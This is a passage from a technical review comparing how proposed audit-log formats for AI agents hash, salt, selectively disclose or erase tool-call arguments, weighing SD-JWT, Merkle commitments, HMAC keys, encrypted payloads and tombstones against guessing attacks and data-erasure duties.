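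Sharif writes that the fingerprint "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", but this doesn't account for someone guessing the data and checking whether its fingerprint matches. Several paragraphs of reasoning would make the content hard to guess, but a bank transfer with a standard reply and no recorded reasoning may be little harder to guess than its arguments alone. Sharif doesn't distinguish between these cases, and his security section covers tampering, false entries, clock manipulation, chain breaks and replayed records, but not guessing.

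Elsewhere, Sharif requires operators to identify which records contain personal data "(even in hashed form)" and to respond to erasure requests within 30 days. This could be consistent with his claim about the fingerprint, though the two seem to conflict, because European regulators treat a digest as personal data for an operator that still has the original, whether or not anyone else could recover the original from the digest.

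When a customer asks for erasure, the operator has to find her records. An operator that kept the arguments in a separate store can search there and use the record numbers to find the matching log entries. One that kept only digests would have to guess the arguments in her records, hash the guesses and look for matches. If that search worked, a thief with the same information could also use it to find her records.

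Some content can also enter Sharif's log in readable form. In his sample, the cost field reveals the payment's amount. He defines that field as the estimated cost of the action, such as computing and API calls, so a developer who followed the definition might not put the payment there. Error records must include a human-readable message. If a person overrides the agent, the record can describe the action the agent would otherwise have taken, and Sharif doesn't say whether to hash the arguments in that description.

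The sample's `parameters_hash` for the sanctions-screening call also begins with `e3b0c44298fc1c14`, which many programmers would recognize as the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 digest of an empty string. Kamimura's sample uses the same digest for the identity of the person making a request. Both are presumably placeholders and reveal nothing about anyone. In a real log, this digest would be a giveaway, like the digest of "0" in New York's taxi records.

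Sahu also recommends a digest wherever a receipt must refer to content, and his privacy section has no warning about short or predictable values. He suggests selective disclosure when an operator needs to show a value to only some auditors. He recommends recording "identifiers" too, which could mean random transaction numbers or customers' account numbers. Those carry very different risks.

SafeAI is a toolkit that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool requests, and can block or redact content that breaks a policy. By default, it logs a SHA-256 digest of the content it checked and deletes the entry after 90 days. SafeAI's *Audit Logging* advises against storing the content itself. Operators can switch to SHA-512, but that wouldn't prevent someone from guessing the content.

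Two sample texts in the guide show how much the protection varies. One contains an API key. Real keys are usually long random strings, so the digest would hide one well. The other is a US Social Security number with the label "SSN". The FTC uses Social Security numbers as its example of an easily guessed value. SafeAI can also log a tag such as `personal.pii` beside the digest, so a reader knows what kind of value to guess. The developers say that the digest lets operators verify an input "without storing sensitive data", which is fair for the API key but not for the Social Security number.

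### Warnings about guessable values

Mih and Sokolov state that bare digests of low-entropy fields are not confidential. They also require any format that uses salts to specify this, and they forbid verifiers from adding a salt on their own. Otherwise two honest parties could compute different digests from the same value, and an investigator might mistake the difference for tampering.

Mih and Sokolov also warn about the labels that accompany a digest. Their format can include a list of references to other documents, each with a type, a purpose and a digest. The pattern of references can reveal information even if nobody can guess the documents. They therefore prohibit secrets and unnecessary personal data in the labels, and advise leaving the list out if public readers shouldn't see it.

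Kamimura's draft covers requests to generate text, images or other content, not tool calls, but the same question arises. The draft would let outsiders check an AI company's claim that it refuses harmful requests. The system records each request before its safety checks begin, then records whether it refused, produced the content or failed. The first record must contain a digest of the prompt, and the operator must not store the prompt itself.

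In the October 2026 revision, Kamimura acknowledges that someone with a list of prompts could hash them and find out which one a person had used. The draft suggests defending against this by controlling who can query the records, limiting how fast they can do it, and keeping the records for a limited time, but it doesn't suggest a salt or a key.

Access controls and rate limits help only while the records stay behind the operator's query system. Kamimura also describes "evidence packs", collections of records that an operator can give to a regulator or auditor. Anyone who has a pack can test guesses as fast as their computer allows. Limiting retention may not help much either, because Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months in a basic deployment, two years where regulations require records, and five years for the highest level of assurance.

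Kamimura doesn't give a reason for leaving out the salt, but one may be that an investigator who already has a harmful prompt can search the records for its bare digest without asking the company for anything. With a secret salt, the company would have to cooperate, and Kamimura wants outsiders to be able to verify refusals without relying on the company's word. The privacy risk is probably lower for prompts than for most tool arguments, because a guesser needs the exact wording, but it is higher for prompts that many people copy from the same website.

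### Three tiers and an allow-list

Mih's rules are the strictest of the six drafts. Like Kamimura, Mih designs records for SCITT, an IETF architecture in which an outside service registers signed statements in a log that only accepts additions. Once an operator has registered a record there, nobody can edit it or take it back. Mih concludes that developers should keep information out unless they have a reason to include it, and sorts every candidate field into one of three tiers:

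- **Clear:** labels that don't identify a person or reveal content, such as the agent's name or the number of a tool call. The log may show these in readable form.
- **Digest only:** content that someone may need to verify later but shouldn't see now.
- **Never enters:** user, session and account identifiers, along with passwords, keys and other secrets. These must not enter the record in any form, including as digests.

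The tiers come from the August 2026 revision of the draft. Mih posted a newer one, numbered 06, in late November.

Mih excludes user identifiers because someone could recover them from their digests by guessing. If an operator needs to connect records about the same person, Mih recommends an encrypted identifier or a pairwise one, which is used in only one relationship so that different recipients can't match their records. As with Pandurangan's suggestion for the taxi data, someone with only the log can't tell whose records they are.

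The format makes up for some of the missing content by recording the results of checks. A record can show that a named check passed or failed, how serious a failure would be, and whether the check could block the action. An auditor might learn that a payment passed a spending-limit check without seeing the amount. To confirm that the operator applied the right limit, the auditor would also need the operator's private rules and the evidence behind the result.

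Mih advises developers to enforce the tiers with an allow-list, a list of the fields that may enter the record. The logging software drops everything else. With a block-list, the software removes only what is listed and keeps the rest. Zscaler's five words are a block-list, while Solace's fixed set of fields is in effect an allow-list.

Block-lists and allow-lists treat new fields differently. If an update to a payment agent adds a field for the customer's date of birth, a block-list written before the update doesn't mention the field, so the date goes into the log, perhaps without anyone noticing. An allow-list leaves the date out until a developer chooses to include it. Mih considers exclusion the right default when nobody can withdraw a record, and advises developers to publish their allow-lists so that customers can see what the software records without reading its code.

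This argument is convincing for a permanent register but weaker for an ordinary log like Zscaler's, where an operator who discovers a mistake can delete the entries, although copies may already have gone elsewhere. An allow-list also has a drawback that Mih doesn't discuss. If the update adds a useful transaction number instead of a date of birth, the allow-list drops that too, and the operator may not notice until an investigator asks for it.

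Approving a field also doesn't control what software puts in it. Solace warns that user names, tool names and agent names partly come from outside the platform. An attacker could use them to insert fake log entries if the operator chose an unsuitable format. An error message could also contain an account number, which an allow-list that permits error messages would let through.

### The same action under both sets of rules

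Sharif and Mih would treat the parts of a refund to a customer as follows:

| Part of the action | Sharif | Mih |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | A required digest | A recommended digest once the agent has sent the request |
| Session identifier | Required, in readable form | Left out, even as a digest |
| Customer's account number | Hashed with the other arguments | Left out, even as a digest |
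| Password or key in the arguments | Hashed with the other arguments | Left out, even as a digest |
| Person who intervened | A pseudonym or role | Only the fact that a human decided |
| Model's reasoning | An optional digest | A digest, if included at all |

Mih's reasoning holds for the account number but not for every session identifier. Sharif requires the session identifier to be a standard random one with 122 random bits, which nobody could find by trying candidates. A better objection is that a session identifier connects all the actions in a session, though an investigator usually needs that connection. Long random API keys are equally hard to guess, but passwords often aren't.

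A blanket ban is still easier to follow than a rule that requires developers to estimate how predictable each value is. It hinders investigators little when it covers passwords and keys, because they seldom need the secret itself. It hinders them more when they want to know who intervened in a decision, because they can trace Sharif's pseudonym to a person but can't do the same with the word "human" in Mih's record.

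Mih doesn't explain which tier's rule applies when an identifier is part of a larger piece of content. For example, the refund request contains the customer's account number. Mih allows a digest of the request, but account identifiers must not enter the record, even as a digest.

If the ban applies, the operator has to remove the account number before hashing the request, so the digest can confirm the amount but not who received the money. Otherwise, the operator can hash the complete request. Mih repeats the warning about low-entropy values and recommends salts for the digests of the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind a check, but doesn't mention the digest of the request there. A developer could therefore follow the field definitions and log an unsalted digest of an account number, an amount and a currency, just as Sharif's format requires.

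## Salted commitments that reveal one field at a time

An operator can hash each argument of a payment separately, with its own secret salt, so that each digest is a commitment to one value. If the operator later gives an auditor only the salt for the amount, the auditor can check the amount without learning who received the money. A published standard describes this method. Two of the Internet-Drafts on agent records adapt it, but only Farley's version can cover a tool call's arguments.

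### The SD-JWT standard

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the standard method, SD-JWT. A JSON Web Token is a signed piece of JSON, often used to identify a user to a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force approved SD-JWT after public review, so it carries more weight than an Internet-Draft.

In the standard, an issuer signs a token containing many facts about a person, a holder keeps it, and a verifier sees only the facts the holder chooses to reveal, such as an address but not a birthdate. For an agent's log, the gateway that writes the records could be the issuer, the operator could be the holder, and an auditor could be the verifier.

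For each field that the holder may want to hide, the issuer does the following:

1. Generate a random salt, preferably of 128 bits, and never use it for another field.
2. Put the salt, the field's name and its value in a JSON list, and encode the list as base64url, which writes bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. The resulting string is the "disclosure".
3. Hash the disclosure and put the digest in a list called `_sd` in the token, in place of the field.
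4. Sign the token and give the holder the disclosures separately.

One of the standard's examples hides a surname. The list is `["_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es", "family_name", "Möbius"]`, and the digest of its disclosure begins with `X9yH0Ajr`. To reveal the surname, the holder sends the disclosure. The verifier hashes it, looks for the digest in `_sd` and checks the issuer's signature on the token. The hash covers the field's name, so the holder can't pass off a surname as a first name. Anyone who intercepts a disclosure can read it, because it is encoded in base64url but not encrypted.

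SD-JWT doesn't need canonicalization because the verifier hashes the disclosure exactly as it arrives. It doesn't matter how the issuer encoded the "ö" or where it put spaces. This avoids false alarms when two systems write the same payment differently. But the operator has to keep the original string, because software that rebuilt it from the salt and the value might space it differently and produce a different digest.

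The issuer also decides how finely to divide the data. In one example, Fett and colleagues hide a postal address as one unit, so a verifier receives all of it or none, but hide each of the person's nationalities separately. They also allow one layer of hiding inside another. An operator could use this to hide a tool call's arguments both as a group and individually. The first disclosure to an auditor would show only a list of digests, and further ones would reveal the amount or the payee.

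### A worked example with a company's name

Mih (2026), in *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules*, applies the method to capsules, the records of single agent actions in the three-tier format. The published example starts with a capsule containing `"operator": "acme-corp"`, the organization for which the agent acted. The software that writes the capsule hides this field as follows:

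1. It generates 16 random bytes and writes them as 22 characters, `rIdm2xVvGT-yKjLWOXXJfg`.
2. It builds the list `["rIdm2xVvGT-yKjLWOXXJfg","operator","acme-corp"]` in canonical form.
3. It hashes the list with SHA-256 and writes the digest as 43 base64url characters.
4. It removes the `operator` field and puts the digest in `_sd`.
5. It adds a decoy, which is a digest of random bytes that it doesn't keep, and sorts the list so that the order gives nothing away.
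6. It computes the capsule's identifier from the result.

The finished capsule has two digests in `_sd`, one real and one decoy. A reader who suspects the operator is Acme Corp can't test that guess without the salt.

If an auditor later needs the name, the operator sends the list from step 2, encoded as base64url. The auditor's software decodes the list, recomputes the digest and looks for it in `_sd`. If it finds a match, it restores the `operator` field and confirms that the format allows operators to hide that field. It then runs the ordinary checks on the restored capsule.

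It checks the identifier against the version with the digests, so the identifier stays the same whichever fields the auditor has received. A regulator who receives every field and a business partner who receives only one can therefore confirm that they have the same capsule. They could also share what they know with each other.

Verification fails for an auditor who doesn't receive the operator's name. The base format requires an `operator` field, and Mih requires the overall result to be false if a required field is missing, so that nobody mistakes a partial view for a complete one. Yet one of the two uses Mih gives for the method is to show someone who isn't entitled to know the operator that a check blocked an action. That person's software can report that the name is missing because nobody disclosed it, but it can't report a pass. A program that reads only the overall result would treat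 an intact partial record like a damaged one.

The example is best read as an illustration, because its details don't match the current documents. Mih hashes the list itself, whereas Fett and colleagues hash its base64url text, so the same salt, name and value give different digests, and standard SD-JWT software couldn't verify a capsule without changes. The sample capsule also declares format version 2, but Mih tells verifiers to reject everything except version 4 in the November 2026 revision of the base format. Selective disclosure had already been assigned to a different companion draft in the August revision.

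### Unsalted digests of requests and responses

Acme Corp's name is not one of the tool arguments, which a capsule represents by `request_digest`, a digest of the request the agent sent. The capsule represents the reply by `response_digest`. Mih forbids operators to hide either field because verifiers check them. For example, a capsule may describe an action as "confirmed" only if it contains a digest of the reply. Operators may hide fields such as the agent's identity, the type of action, the reason for a decision and the results of individual checks.

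The base format doesn't salt the two digests. If it did, leaving them visible would do little harm. In the November revision, Mih defines a payload digest as the SHA-256 digest of a value's canonical form and gives `response_digest` as an example. The same definition applies to `request_digest` when an agent sends a request to a language model, and payments have no salted alternative. A payment's arguments would therefore be as easy to guess as before, even if every field that the rules allow to be hidden were hidden.

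The November revision also requires the hash to cover every field of the value, so an operator can't comply with the ban on account identifiers by removing the account number from a request before hashing it. The operator could omit `request_digest`, which Mih recommends but doesn't require after the agent has sent a request, or make sure each request contains a long random number that appears nowhere else in the log. But a confirmed action must include `response_digest`, so a reply consisting only of a status such as "success" would remain easy to guess.

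### One digest for all the fields

Farley's optional commitment mode puts a single digest in the signed receipt, no matter how many fields the operator hides. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each field, then hashing the digests together in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

Suppose an operator commits to five fields of a payment. Each field becomes a leaf of the tree, a small JSON object such as this one:

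`{"name":"amount","salt":"...","value":500}`

Every leaf has its own salt of at least 16 bytes, and Farley recommends 32. The software puts the leaves in canonical form and sorts them by name, giving account, amount, currency, payee and reference. It then applies two formulas, in which || means joining strings of bytes:

leaf digest = SHA-256(0x00 || leaf)

parent digest = SHA-256(0x01 || left digest || right digest)

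The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from parents. Without them, someone might present the two joined digests that form a parent as the content of a leaf.

If the number of leaves isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total. With five leaves, the first four go on the left and the fifth on the right. Writing each field's name for its leaf digest, the calculation is:

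A = SHA-256(0x01 || account || amount)

B = SHA-256(0x01 || currency || payee)

C = SHA-256(0x01 || A || B)

root = SHA-256(0x01 || C || reference)

The receipt contains the root in a field called `committed_fields_root`, and the issuer's signature covers it.

To reveal the amount, the operator sends the field's name, value and salt with an inclusion proof, which shows that the amount leaf belongs to the tree. The proof gives the leaf's position (1, counting from zero), the number of leaves (5) and three digests: the account leaf's, B and the reference leaf's. The auditor hashes the amount leaf, combines the result with the account digest to get A, combines A with B to get C, and combines C with the reference digest to get the root. If this root matches the one in the receipt, the operator committed to that amount when it signed.

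The auditor has now received the digests of the account and reference leaves without asking for them. This is harmless only because each leaf has its own secret salt. If the fields were unsalted, an auditor who asked for the amount could also use the account digest to test guesses at the account number.

Farley's existing receipt types have no fields for a payee or an account, so the operator would have to define its own type, which the format allows. Farley also bans tool arguments from receipts, but the ban presumably applies only to readable arguments, since a salted commitment doesn't expose the argument.

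### Size, structure and work for developers

Counting only the characters in the digests, and leaving out decoys and punctuation, the two methods compare as follows:

| | List of salted digests | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the record for 5 hidden fields | 215 characters | 64 characters |
| Space in the record for 20 hidden fields | 860 characters | 64 characters |
| Digests needed to reveal one field | None | Up to 3 with 5 fields, up to 5 with 20 |
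| What the record shows about the number of hidden fields | An upper limit | Nothing |
| What revealing one field shows about the others | Nothing | How many there are, and how many come before it alphabetically |

Saving about 150 characters on a five-field payment record is unlikely to be enough reason to use a tree. The saving matters more when records have dozens of fields or an outside service charges by size.

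With the tree, someone who has only the record learns less, but an auditor who receives a field learns more. In the payment example, the auditor learns that there are four other fields, one before "amount" alphabetically and three after it. Anyone who knows the operator's usual field names could probably identify the other four.

The list can also reveal which fields are hidden. Mih allows operators to hide only two top-level fields of a capsule, the operator and the agent's identity, and the base format requires both. If either is missing from the readable fields, a reader knows it is hidden, so a decoy conceals almost nothing. Decoys are more useful for optional fields, such as the authority under which the agent acted, because a reader can't tell whether a missing field was hidden or never existed.

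SD-JWT is easier to implement correctly than a tree. Farley recommends it to anyone who wants to reveal parts of a JSON Web Token and doesn't need a tree. Developers who build a tree have to sort names by their bytes, not by any language's alphabetical rules, because a different order gives a different root.

Developers also have to make sure the auditor's software places each digest in a proof on the correct side. The proof doesn't include the side, so the software works it out from the leaf's position and the number of leaves. Farley warns that many programs pad a tree to the next power of two. To reveal the reference in the five-leaf example, the operator sends only one digest, C, but a program that assumed eight leaves would expect three and reject the valid proof. Farley provides test data for a five-field tree to catch this mistake. Developers can also reuse code from Certificate Transparency,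 a system of public logs for website certificates, which builds its trees the same way.

### Keeping the salts

Mih requires operators to keep every disclosure list, including its salt, for as long as anyone may need to see the field. The salts are small, at 16 bytes each, so a call with five hidden fields needs only 80 bytes for them. But the lists also contain the values, so the operator keeps a readable copy of everything it has hidden. The method limits what auditors and people who steal only the log can see, but it doesn't reduce the personal data the operator holds. A thief who also takes the disclosure lists can read every field.

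As with any salted digest, nobody can practically check a field whose salt the operator has lost. An operator could take advantage of this by claiming to have lost the salt for an embarrassing payment. The investigator would know that the operator had committed to something, and the missing salt might look suspicious, but the log couldn't show what the payment was. (Some operators may want to delete salts on purpose, as a way of erasing personal data.)

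Farley lets operators calculate each person's salts from a master secret for that person instead of storing the salts separately, as long as erasing one person's secret can't affect anybody else's records. This makes salts easier to keep, but losing a secret would make every hidden field about that person unprovable.

Predictable salts let attackers test guesses about hidden values again, and reusing a salt for the same name and value in two capsules lets them link the capsules, as Mih warns. Farley's test data uses fixed salts so that developers can compare their results, and Farley forbids using them in real systems. If a developer copied one anyway, anyone with the documentation could test guesses against the resulting digests.

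### Withheld fields and decoys

An auditor who checks a capsule may find digests in `_sd` for which the operator has sent no disclosure. Mih requires the auditor's software to treat them all as decoys and not report them as errors. The auditor can't tell whether the operator added them as padding or is withholding the reason for a decision.

Even an honest operator can't prove later that a particular digest was a decoy, because the software doesn't keep the random bytes behind it. This is useful against a curious business partner, but it is a serious drawback in an investigation, where the operator may have a reason to withhold something.

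Mih makes an exception for the results of checks, such as a record named `spend_limit` with the result "pass". The operator can hide each result separately, but the auditor's software must report how many remain hidden. An auditor might learn that three checks passed and that the operator is withholding two other results. Those two may be failures, since the operator has little reason to hide a pass.

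A Merkle tree is better for this purpose. An inclusion proof gives the number of leaves, so an investigator with the authority to demand every field can tell whether the operator has produced them all. The operator could pad the tree with meaningless fields, but it could reveal those too if it had kept their salts.

A receipt can list the evidence behind a decision, such as a compliance check with the state "satisfied" and a source for that claim. Farley also requires the operator to reveal each entry whole or not at all, because an auditor who saw "satisfied" without the source couldn't judge whether anyone independent had confirmed it. The auditor must not assume that the revealed entries are the only ones.

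### Proofs about a hidden amount

An auditor may need to know only that a payment was below a limit. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that a committed amount was less than 10,000 pounds.

Farley covers only how to attach such a proof to a receipt. If a committed field refers to a zero-knowledge proof from another system, the proof must include the receipt's `committed_fields_root` among its public inputs. Otherwise an operator could take a valid proof from the receipt for a small payment and attach it to the receipt for a large one. Farley mentions libzk, a Google library for proofs about existing credentials, as a possible source of proofs.

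Neither Farley nor Mih specifies a proof that an amount is below a limit, or reports how large such a proof would be or how long it would take to produce. The proof would have to show that the hidden amount and its salt belong to a leaf under the signed root, and that the amount is below the limit. An operator whose agents make thousands of payments an hour would need to know the size and time required before relying on such proofs.

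For now, an auditor who sees that `spend_limit` passed has to trust the operator's calculation. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust, but the auditor would still need the bank's records.

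## Encrypted content, keyed hashes and deletion

Salted commitments need a separate secret for every field. An operator can instead hash all its records with one secret key, or encrypt the arguments and delete them after a few months. Both are simpler to run, but anyone who holds the single key can test guesses against every record, and several published designs delete the content but keep a digest that can be used to guess it.

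### One key for the whole log

HMAC hashes the message twice and mixes in the key both times:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) || H((K ⊕ ipad) || m))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, K is the key padded to a standard length, and ipad and opad are fixed public constants. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Someone who suspects that a payee is called Smith can't compute the digest of "Smith" without K, and a random 128-bit key has too many possible values to search. The second hash prevents forgery. If a program put the key in front of the message and hashed once with SHA-256, anyone with the digest could compute valid digests for some longer messages without knowing the key.

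Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and API keys used by other software, uses HMAC in its audit log. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, the log contains the full request and response for almost every interaction, with HMAC-SHA256 digests in place of most text values. HashiCorp calls the secret used to compute these digests a salt, but it works as a key.

An investigator with a suspected value can send it to Vault, which returns the digest to look for. HashiCorp's */sys/audit-hash* describes this as a way to discover whether a given text appears in the log, so anyone with permission to use it can also test guesses. Each guess has to go through Vault, though, and the operator can withdraw the permission. This request isn't on HashiCorp's list of requests that Vault doesn't audit, so the log should also show who has been checking values. An auditor who received the key could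 test guesses offline, with no record of it in the log.

An auditor who doesn't receive the key has to trust the operator's calculation. An operator that wanted to hide a payment could return the digest of something else, and the auditor would find no match in the log. With salted commitments, the operator can instead hand over the salt for one record and let the auditor do the calculation.

Vault hashes only text. It leaves numbers and true-or-false values readable, so an amount of 500 would appear in the log if sent as a number but not if sent as text. HashiCorp recommends sending all sensitive data as text, which is harder for an agent because the tool's schema usually fixes the type. A payment tool, for example, may well require a number for the amount.

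### Changing the key

Changing the key stops a reader from linking older records with newer ones by matching their digests, but it can also stop the operator from checking the older records. If an operator disables and re-enables a Vault audit device (the component that writes the log), Vault creates a new salt. HashiCorp warns that nobody can then compute digests to compare with the earlier entries, although those entries are intact.

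An operator that changes keys on a schedule would therefore keep the old ones. With monthly keys, an investigator searching a year of records for one payee computes twelve digests instead of one. A reader without the keys could tell that two payments in March went to the same payee, but could not match a payment in March with one in April.

Determe, Azzagnuni and colleagues (2022), in *MAC address anonymization for crowd counting*, describe a system that changes its secret every minute. Sensors at public events pick up phones' MAC addresses and hash each one together with two peppers, which are secret values that the system stores apart from the digests:

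identifier = SHA-256(sensor pepper || server pepper || MAC address), cut to 64 bits

Each pepper is 128 bits long. The sensor pepper never changes, and the central server never stores it. The server generates a new server pepper for each minute and sends these peppers to the sensors in sets of 20. The server and the sensors delete each server pepper when its minute has passed, so someone who breaks into the server later finds identifiers but not the peppers used to make them.

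An attacker who knows the MAC address behind one identifier could try to find the peppers by searching. Determe and colleagues calculated how long this would take with a million consumer graphics cards, which together could compute about 5.7 × 10^15 digests per second. Trying every pair of peppers would take 6.47 × 10^53 years. If one of the two had leaked, trying every value of the other would still take 1.9 × 10^15 years. On average, the attacker would need half as long in either case. Both figures assume that the peppers are truly random. If both peppers leaked, the attacker could go back to guessing MAC addresses. Slow hashing would hinder that, but Determe and colleagues rejected bcrypt and Argon2 as too demanding for the sensors.

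The system can still count phones, because all the sensors use the same peppers in the same minute. But nobody, including the organizers, can follow a phone from one minute to the next. Small differences between the sensors' clocks matter about 0.033% of the time. With ten million addresses in one minute, the calculated collision rate is roughly 10^-12.5.

Deleting the key after a minute would ruin an audit trail, because nobody could check a payee the next day. An operator could keep each month's key for as long as it has to answer questions about that month, and then destroy it. The digests would remain in the log, but nobody could test a guess against them. This works well for erasing a whole month of records, but not for a single customer's erasure request, because the same key covers everyone else's records from that month.

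### Encrypted arguments that the operator later clears

*aiAuthZ* keeps the arguments themselves for a limited time. Its gateway stands between an agent and its tools, decides whether to allow each call, and records the decision:

1. The gateway encrypts the sensitive columns of its database, including messages, tool arguments and results. It uses AES-256-GCM, a standard encryption method, with one master key.
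2. It adds a row to the audit chain for every decision. The row's hash is a SHA-256 digest of the previous row's hash, the row's sequence number and its main fields in canonical JSON. These fields cover the decision and digests of the content, but not the encrypted content.
3. When a row is older than the retention period, a redaction pass empties its encrypted columns and marks it as redacted. The row itself stays.
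4. The gateway adds a new row to record the redaction.
5. To verify the chain, the software recomputes every row's hash from the beginning and reports the first break.

The check in step 5 still succeeds because the redaction pass changed nothing that the hashes cover. Investigators can answer most of their questions by reading the full arguments before the operator clears them. Afterwards, they can still establish when the gateway made each decision and what it decided.

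*aiAuthZ* calls this crypto-erasure. The term often refers to destroying an encryption key, which makes every copy of the encrypted data unreadable, including backups. Here the operator has to keep the master key because the gateway needs it for newer rows. Old backups would still contain the cleared arguments, which the master key could decrypt, so the operator has to delete those backups too.

The digests in the audit rows also survive. For messages, the paper specifies a SHA-256 digest of the content with no salt or key. It doesn't specify how the gateway hashes tool arguments, and it names no key for any of the digests, so probably none of them are salted or keyed. If so, someone with a copy of the redacted table could guess a short message such as "yes, pay it", or a payment of a round sum to a regular supplier, and confirm the guess. The cleared payloads are "unrecoverable", as the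 paper describes them, only if nobody could guess their content.

The gateway could fix this by hashing each payload together with a fresh random value, storing that value in the encrypted columns, and clearing it when the payload is cleared. The chain would still verify, and nobody could test guesses about the payload against the remaining digest.

Two other traces could remain after redaction. The gateway records its reason for refusing a call, and one of the paper's examples, `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, includes a readable file path. That path may come from the rule that blocked the call. If it comes from the agent's request, the record of a refused email might include the recipient's address. If the row's hash covers the reason, the operator could not then remove the address without breaking the chain. The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes, each containing a digest of the user's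 message. People can forward or screenshot these receipts, and the operator cannot redact those copies.

### Hashing the encrypted copy

*Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent logs, would hash the encrypted version of each entry instead of the readable one. Someone without the key can't encrypt a guess to check it against the hash. The operator would use a separate key for each "entity", presumably a customer or user. Destroying an entity's key would make its entries unreadable in every backup, but the hashes would still verify. This deals with both weaknesses of *aiAuthZ*'s method, but the paper leaves the implementation to future work.

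A hash of encrypted data may not prove which message was encrypted. With some common methods, including AES-GCM, a person who chooses the keys can construct one encrypted text that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys. A dishonest operator could log such a text and later reveal whichever payment suited it. Recording a digest of the key beside the entry would prevent this, and would be safe because nobody can guess a random key.

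Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, encrypt each event separately so that an operator can show an auditor only the relevant ones. They derive the keys in two steps:

epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch identifier)

event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function, built on HMAC, that derives keys from a secret. An epoch is a batch of consecutive events, for example 100. To disclose three events, the operator gives the auditor the keys for those events. The auditor can't calculate the epoch key from them, so the other 97 events stay undisclosed.

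Erasing one event is harder because the operator can derive its deleted key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore tell operators to destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key. But by their formula, anyone with the master secret can derive the epoch key again, so the operator would have to deal with the master secret too. Destroying an epoch key also makes every other event in the batch unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues present the method as an operational tool and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

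Even then, the event's record contains a hash of the readable payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a record without its key "reveals nothing about the event's content", but they describe no salt or key for this hash, so a reader could use it to test guesses about the payload. The payload would often be hard to guess because it includes the arguments, the tool's reply, the policy result and digests of the software. A long random transaction number in the reply would protect it well, while a reply of "success" would add almost no protection.

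### Tombstones

In Sharif's format, the chain covers the whole record, so an operator can't clear part of a record without breaking a link. When a customer asks for erasure, the operator replaces the record with a tombstone. The tombstone keeps the original's identifier, time and link to the previous record. It also gives the type of action and the date and reason for the deletion. The operator deletes everything else, including `parameters_hash`.

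The next record still contains the original record's digest, which doesn't match the tombstone. The tombstone therefore stores the original digest in a field called `tombstone_hash`, which verification software uses to accept the mismatch.

This arrangement leaves the tombstone outside the chain, so someone could change the date or reason for the deletion and the links would still verify. An operator could also delete the record of an embarrassing payment and falsely cite the GDPR as the reason. An investigator who finds a tombstone should probably ask to see the customer's deletion request. *aiAuthZ* handles this better by recording each redaction as a new row in the chain.

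Two digests of the deleted material may remain. The first, `tombstone_hash`, covers the entire original record. If that record contained a nonce with 128 random bits and the operator has deleted it, the nonce acts as a salt, and nobody can test guesses about the deleted content against the hash. But the nonce is optional and is meant to detect replayed records. Without it, someone testing a guess would only have to reconstruct the other fields, some of which are still in the tombstone.

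The second is `content_fingerprint`, which Sharif recommends keeping in the tombstone as proof that the content existed. Because it is a bare digest, anyone who guesses the content can confirm the guess. If the record was a refund of a round sum to a known customer, someone could use the tombstone to confirm the details the customer wanted erased. Sharif writes that tombstones remove "all personal data from the record", but that is not true here. Keeping the fingerprint is only a recommendation, so an operator can avoid the problem by dropping it.

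Replacing one record with a tombstone may not be enough either. If the operator replaced record 5 of the sample payment log, record 4 would still show the amount in plain text, and record 2 would still contain a digest of the name the agent screened.

*Right to History* suggests that laws requiring logs for high-risk AI systems may override some erasure requests. The EDPB expects organizations to erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended, so such a law would only delay the deletion.

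### What the prototypes measured

| Work | Workload | Overhead | Tampering detected | Test of recovering hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | 15 language models, 8 attack scenarios | At most 0.03 ms per decision | Tests with edits and deletions all passed | None |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Up to 10,000 synthetic events, 30 runs | 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per event | All edits, deletions, reorderings and rival versions | None |
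| *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* | None | Not measured | Not measured | None |

The main experiments in *aiAuthZ* test whether the gateway blocks dangerous tool calls, not how well it protects the log. The gateway's software passed all 58 of its automated tests, some of which cover crypto-erasure. This is evidence that the redaction works as designed, but not that someone trying to guess the redacted content would fail.

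Bindschaedler and colleagues give the more detailed measurements of a log. Their full system used roughly twice the time and storage of plain JSON logging, which took 0.020 ms and 272 bytes per event on the same machine. About one event in a hundred took 30 ms or longer, because the software had to sign a blockchain transaction to close a batch. A replay of 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

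They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine out of ten edits and deletions but missed changes to the last event. Adding a Merkle tree for each batch made those changes detectable. Detecting a second, internally consistent version of the log required comparing it with digests that the operator had published earlier.

None of the five configurations in these tests added encryption, so the 0.048 ms presumably leaves out the time needed to encrypt the arguments. A log-search test also relied on readable fields. A search by field found the one relevant policy check, whereas a text search of a plain log returned 79 matches. With encryption, an investigator would have to decrypt the events before searching them, and an auditor with keys to only three events could not run the search.

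Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested a prototype that uses receipts to link each claim in an agent's answer to its source and to the actions that produced it. The prototype detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute material from elsewhere, and checking a receipt took 0.47 ms. The receipts don't hide the quoted source text, because they contain it in readable form beside its SHA-256 digest.

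*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes an architecture but does not evaluate its performance or security. It lists retention and legally required deletion among the open questions.

The measurements suggest that keeping a tamper-evident log would not slow an agent much, since most tool calls take far longer than a twentieth of a millisecond. They do not show how well the designs hide the calls' arguments.

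### Anchors that nobody can withdraw

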